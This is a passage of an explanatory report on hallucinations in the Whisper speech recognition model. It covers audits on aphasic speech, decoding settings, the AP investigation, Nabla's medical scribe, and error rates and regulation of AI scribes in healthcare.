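Pauses seem to raise the odds of invented text, but other features of aphasic speech probably matter too. In the regression, the extra silence in aphasic speech multiplies the odds by about 1.28. But speakers with aphasia also said four fewer words per clip, which multiplies the odds by about 0.80, so the two effects nearly cancel. Aphasia itself multiplies the odds by an estimated 1.44, about the size of the whole gap, though this estimate is imprecise (the 95% range is 0.97 to 2.2). Aphasia is significant in five of the six alternative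 regressions in the paper's appendix.

The same team later tested some possible triggers by editing 241 AphasiaBank clips in seven ways and running them through Whisper in February 2024. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten seconds of silence at the start of a clip did not significantly increase hallucinations. Loud noise throughout the clip did increase them, as did cutting the clip off mid-sentence, after which Whisper tended to add a word or two that completed the thought. Across the edited clips and their originals, 7.8% of transcripts had a hallucination. The experiment did not test silence in the middle of speech, where people with aphasia often pause.

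### Why the two runs differed

The audit used the service's default temperature, which OpenAI gives as 0. At that setting the decoder should always take the most probable token, so Koenecke and colleagues were surprised that the invented text varied. They suggested that Whisper might rely too heavily on language modelling.

A simpler explanation for the variation is that the service automatically retries at higher temperatures. The decoder then picks tokens partly at random, so a difficult clip can get a different text each time. Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, a copy of OpenAI's API documentation dated 28 June 2023, mentions the automatic increase. The copy dates from eight weeks after the May run, so the retries were probably in place during the run.

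However, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Inconsistencies in the Temperature parameter in Transcriptions endpoint*, suggests from a single recording that leaving the temperature out, as the audit did, may not be the same as setting it to 0. The developer repeatedly transcribed 34 seconds of French speech. With no temperature specified, the transcript was correct by the developer's account and varied slightly between runs. With the temperature set to 0, the service returned one looping sentence every time, although the compression check should have rejected it.

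Retries can explain why the invented words changed between runs, but Whisper must already have had trouble with the clip. The fluent sentences probably still come from language patterns the decoder learned in training. Koenecke and colleagues recommended that OpenAI make the default settings less random. That could make the inventions more consistent without making them rarer, which would make them harder to find by comparing two runs.

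### Rival services and the December 2023 retest

Koenecke and colleagues checked how services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI transcribed the 187 clips and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, and the comparison left out the other 12,953, some of which may have led the other services to invent text. The result therefore does not give those services' overall rates, though it shows that they could transcribe these recordings without inventing sentences.

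In December 2023 the team ran the 187 clips through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The average in April and May had been 156 per run, and the drop is far too large to be chance. The researchers credited updates to Whisper in late November. OpenAI's API reference still describes the model behind the service as "Whisper V2", so the improvement probably came from the surrounding software rather than a switch to large-v3.

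Retesting old failures cannot detect new ones, so the team also ran Whisper on 250 clips drawn at random from the original 13,140. In one, Whisper added a question about a "Dorothy Maxwell" whom the speaker never mentioned, a hallucination that had not appeared in the spring. One case in 250 is 0.4%, but with so few clips the true rate of new failures could be between almost zero and about 2%. The retest therefore shows that OpenAI fixed most of the known failures, but it does not show how far the overall rate fell.

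### Later tests on real speech

Mei and colleagues also repeated the audit with 6,185 longer AphasiaBank clips, which they had transcribed in October 2023, before the updates. These clips averaged 39 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 71 seconds for the control group. They selected 1,198 transcripts with unusually poor accuracy scores and checked those by hand, instead of comparing two runs. They found hallucinations in 56 clips, so the rate was at least 0.9%. In 35 of these, Whisper had written text in another language, which the first audit did not count.

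Of the 56 clips, 53 came from speakers with aphasia, or 1.2% of their clips, compared with 0.2% for the control group. This time both aphasia and the share of silence were significant in the regression. But the selection method may exaggerate the gap. Control clips averaged 100 words and aphasia clips 27, so a ten-word invented sentence lowers a control clip's accuracy score much less, and the researchers were less likely to check that clip. They found no hallucinations in five rival services, but only spot-checked those transcripts.

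Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) compared models more fairly in *HALAS*, using company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. They ran seven models on 57,390 clips and kept 3,611 of those on which the models disagreed most, so the selection did not depend on Whisper's failures alone. Two people checked each transcript against the audio, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Clips with a hallucination | WER |
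|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% |
| CrisperWhisper (large-v2 with further training) | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% |

All three NVIDIA models hallucinated more often than large-v3, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's models. Large-v3 also did much better than large-v2, the version behind OpenAI's service. The percentages are high because the researchers chose difficult clips. Large-v3's rate across all 57,390 clips would be at least 1.5%, which assumes it invented nothing in the clips they left out.

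This minimum is not directly comparable with the 2023 audit, because Barański and colleagues counted even a single invented "okay" as a hallucination. On average, a model's ten most common hallucinations, mostly short phrases such as "you" and "thank you", made up 55% of all its hallucinations. But when the researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to rate severity, it classified more than a quarter of large-v3's hallucinations as seriously changing the meaning.

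A test on dental records found a much larger difference in hallucinations between Whisper and its rivals. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports hallucinations in 57 of 200 transcripts (28.5%) from OpenAI's large-v2 service. The nine other systems and configurations, including gpt-4o-transcribe, had one in total. Whisper still had a higher median score for word overlap with the correct text than Amazon's and Google's medical services, which had no hallucinations, so a buyer comparing only these scores would have preferred Whisper to both.

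Settings also affect how much text Whisper invents. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) tested Whisper on recordings from a poetry archive, using an option that skips silence around suspected hallucinations. Whisper wrote nothing beyond the end of the audio, and its rate of added words (1.3%) matched the average for all the systems tested. OpenAI added this option in late 2023, and Koenecke and colleagues did not use it in their retest.

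Whisper lets users supply a prompt, which is text for the decoder to continue from. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes using prompts to make Whisper keep hesitations such as "uh". The most successful prompt raised the share of hesitations it transcribed from 2.5% to 40.8%. Other prompts led it to invent text, including a sentence about picking the right suitcase and a YouTube-style farewell, though neither speaker had said anything similar.

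Whisper's own scores are a poor guide to such errors. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tried to detect large-v3's hallucinations in the earnings calls from the three scores that Whisper uses to decide when to retry a passage and when to treat it as silence. Their detector had an F1 score of 23.6%. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A detector based on the decoder's activations found about two-thirds of the hallucinations without a reference transcript, but at least three in ten of its warnings were false.

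## Reports from use: the AP investigation and Nabla

Whisper reached many users because anyone can download it, adapt it and build it into a product. Burke and Schellmann (2024) investigated it for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. Their article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that one recent version had more than 4.2 million downloads from Hugging Face in a month. By August 2026, Hugging Face listed 7.8 million monthly downloads for large-v3-turbo alone. The AP did not name the version it counted, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. They also do not show how many people use Whisper, because one server may download the same file many times, while people who use Whisper inside another company's product never download it.

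Microsoft and Oracle offer Whisper on their cloud platforms, and OpenAI built it into some versions of ChatGPT. Programs such as whisper.cpp run the model on an ordinary laptop, so a reporter can transcribe a confidential interview without sending the recording to anyone. Developers can also fine-tune Whisper for a language or task with as little as five hours of transcribed audio.

Whisper saves labour compared with typing every word. Northeastern University Library's *Using AI to Automate Library Captioning* reports that Whisper halved captioning time as soon as the team adopted it in summer 2023. Emory University's library in Atlanta had students correct Whisper's captions for 361 archive recordings, totalling more than 200 hours. Emory Libraries' *New digital training website, captioned videos make Emory resources more accessible* calls Whisper useful but warns that transcription programs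 sometimes insert fabricated text, which makes the students' review important. The students could catch such text because they had the recordings and time to check them.

### The AP investigation

The AP published its story on 26 October 2024, after interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. Three of them estimated how often they had found hallucinations:

- A University of Michigan researcher who was studying public meetings found them in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model.
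- A machine learning engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions.
- A developer found them in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he had made with Whisper.

These accounts show that people encountered the problem in ordinary work, but the figures are hard to interpret. Burke and Schellmann do not give the Whisper versions, the settings or the lengths of the recordings. The three people may also have defined invented text differently, since one might count a stray "thank you" and another only whole invented sentences. People who have had trouble with a tool are also probably more willing to talk to reporters.

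The story is not independent of the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, which supplied its examples of invented text. The story does not mention that Schellmann also co-wrote the audit, but the AP disclosed that its partner on the story, the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, had paid for part of the audit.

Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs Gallaudet University's Technology Access Program, told the AP that invented captions are a particular danger for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Deaf viewers cannot check a caption against the sound, as hearing viewers can, and the false sentences are as fluent as the real ones, so they have no way to tell them apart.

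OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback when it updates its models. A spokesperson told the trade journalist Andrea Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that the company's policies prohibit API customers from using Whisper in certain high-stakes decisions. For the open model, OpenAI only recommends against high-risk uses, such as decisions in which a transcription error could have serious consequences. OpenAI can enforce its policies against a customer, but it cannot take back downloaded weights, and the MIT licence permits any use. Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, a catalogue entry from April 2025, gives a weaker warning than OpenAI's, advising only "caution" in high-risk domains.

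### From ten-second clips to whole recordings

The rates in the AP story look far higher than the audit's 1.2%, but the audit counted clips of about ten seconds, while at least two of the three people counted whole transcripts. A longer recording gives Whisper more chances to invent something. If each clip has a probability p of a hallucination, the probability of at least one in a recording of n clips is:

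P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A ten-minute recording has 60 ten-second clips, so at the audit's rate the probability that at least one contains invented text is 1 − 0.988⁶⁰, or about 52%. The last column of the table shows this probability if the rate per clip were a third as high.

| Length of recording | Ten-second clips | At least one hallucination, at 1.2% per clip | At 0.4% per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 7% | 2% |
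| 10 minutes | 60 | 52% | 21% |
| 22 minutes | 132 | 80% | 41% |
| 1 hour | 360 | 99% | 76% |

The audit's rate amounts to about four hallucinations per hour, and public meetings often last an hour or more. The Michigan researcher could therefore have found invented text in eight of ten transcripts even if Whisper hallucinated no more often than it did in the audit. Most of the text in those transcripts could still have been accurate.

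This calculation assumes that the audio resembles the audit's interviews and that a hallucination in one clip does not make another more likely. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A meeting recorded with a distant microphone may have a higher hallucination rate. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult recordings, partly because Whisper can use its own earlier text as context.

Far fewer recordings are affected if hallucinations cluster in difficult ones. If one recording in five has a hallucination rate of 6% per clip and the others have none, the overall rate is still 1.2%, but only about 20% of ten-minute recordings contain invented text, instead of 52%. The AP's figures are therefore compatible with the audit's, but the audit does not confirm them.

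### How Nabla used Whisper

The AP's main medical example was Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Its AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The AP reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool and that it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla responded within days. *How Nabla uses Whisper*, by Raison and Humeau, gave higher figures of 45,000 clinicians, 85 organizations and 9 million visits.

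Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical speech. *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters*, an earlier post by its engineers Stern and Humeau, describes fine-tuning on 1,326 hours of French and English audio. The engineers measured the share of spoken medical terms that each model got wrong. In English the share fell from 26.7% with large-v2 to 19.6% with their best model, and in French from 27.2% to 13.4%. This measure does not capture invented text, because it counts only terms that somebody said. A model could add a drug that nobody mentioned without changing its score.

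By October 2024, Nabla had trained its model on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical consultations, a project that took three years and $5 million. Raison and Humeau also describe safeguards outside the speech model. Software drafts a note from the transcript, which does not go directly into the patient's record. The software then splits the note into individual facts and uses a language model to check whether the transcript and the patient's other information support each one. The clinician reviews the note soon after the visit.

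The fact check can catch errors that the software introduces when it writes the note, but it cannot reliably catch errors in the transcript. For example, if a doctor says "keep taking the ibuprofen" and pauses, and the speech model adds "and start amoxicillin", the fact check may miss the addition.

1. The transcript now includes amoxicillin, and the software lists it in the note as a new prescription.
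2. The language model looks for amoxicillin in the transcript, finds it and accepts the fact.

A reader might catch the error if the patient's other information included a penicillin allergy, but usually that information would not help, because a new prescription would not yet be in the record. Only the recording, or someone who was in the room, could show that the doctor never said those words.

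Nabla's tool erased the recordings. The company's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the AP it did this for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla answered that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could keep the audio of an individual visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented.

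Both concerns are reasonable. The AP story also reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to let a health network give technology companies the audio of her child's appointment. Keeping each recording only until the clinician approves the note would let the clinician check doubtful passages without creating a permanent archive, though nobody could investigate an error discovered later.

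Without the audio, the clinician's memory is the main protection against an error in the transcript. Based on feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians, Raison and Humeau wrote that hallucination "has never been reported as a significant issue", but clinicians can report only the errors they notice. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings of errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes that clinicians had dictated.

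### Nabla's test on the audit's clips

On 30 October 2024, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run its model on the 187 clips in which the audit had confirmed hallucinations. Reviewers compared the output with the correct transcripts in three passes and found no hallucinations. The company concluded that its model was "immune to the specific issues" in the audit.

The fairest comparison is with Whisper's later result on the same clips. In December 2023, after OpenAI's updates, Whisper produced hallucinations in only 12 of them. The difference between 12 and Nabla's zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, all 12 failures would fall to Whisper about once in 4,000 tests. Nabla's extra training may well have helped, but most of the improvement since spring 2023 was available to any customer of OpenAI's service.

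The test is weak evidence of how often Nabla's model invents text in general, because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. The same was true of the audit's comparison with five rival services, which also produced no comparable hallucinations. Even a random sample of 187 clips would have been too small, because a model that hallucinated in 1.6% of clips, slightly more than Whisper did across the whole audit, would produce no hallucinations in 187 clips about 5% of the time. The clips were also single sentences from research interviews, while a consultation can include long pauses, typing and people talking at once.

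Nabla's account of its model dates from 2024, and the company may have replaced the Whisper-based version since then.

### Transcription errors and summary errors in medical notes

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 cover AI scribes that are unnamed or come from other companies. The tests do not identify the speech models, so they cannot show how many errors come from Whisper, but they help distinguish errors in the transcript from errors in the note.

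Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribe tools in a quiet room. Four supplied transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Only 19.5% of these errors, or roughly three per visit, did affect it. The notes from all five tools averaged 16.4 errors, about three-quarters of them omissions. The researchers counted errors in transcripts and notes by different rules, but the gap between three and 16.4 suggests most errors in the notes arose after transcription.

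Medication errors were the most common type in the notes, and many seemed to begin in the transcript. One note left out Stalevo, a drug the patient had mentioned, and replaced another drug, entacapone, with an anticonvulsant. Invented content was relatively rare but included test results. Two clinicians rated an average of three errors per visit as capable of causing moderate to severe harm if they affected a real patient.

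An AI scribe with a better transcript does not always produce a better note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* gives separate ratings for the transcripts and notes of six tools. One tool had a "good" transcript and an "excellent" note, and another had the reverse.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models proposed possible errors, then two further AI reviews rejected any they could defensibly reject, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

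One of the three scribes received written transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition could not have caused its errors. At least one error appeared in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the two scribes that received audio. Transcription may explain part of the difference, but the products also differ in how they write notes.

Some errors have a likely source. One of the listening scribes recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine, which was probably a mishearing. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Some notes of telephone consultations included findings from a physical examination. Those errors more likely arose when the software wrote the note, because there was no examination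 to transcribe.

The overall rate depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. On a sample of the same notes, Fox and colleagues got rates from 28% to 97% using different standards. Their 31.3% is therefore not directly comparable with rates from other tests.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators checked the resulting notes. Nine of the approved systems invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The evaluators judged only the notes, so it is unclear how many of the drug errors came from transcription.

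Accuracy made up only 4% of each vendor's possible score, with no minimum, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The auditor recommended a minimum score and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have checked each note.

### Reported harm and oversight

Patients have found false information in their records. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient whose AI summary contained a wrong diagnosis. The patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed the error and eventually had it corrected, but called the experience "very traumatising". *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another patient in England was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result. In a third case, a scribe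 recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

These cases document distress and false records, but not physical injury, and none is known to involve Whisper. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from volunteers, so they cannot show how common such errors are. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

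Oversight of medical AI tools is still developing. In September 2024, a month before the AP story, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over allegations that it had exaggerated the accuracy of its tools. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the National Health Service (NHS) in England told its organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. But Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that the medicines and devices regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices, although 27 were in use across the NHS in England.

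England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026. The investigators will examine whether scribes have contributed to patient harm and who is responsible for the scribes' safety, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). They found that the channels for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to identify new risks with confidence, so the absence of reported injuries is weak evidence that none have occurred. They expect to publish their findings in summer 2027.
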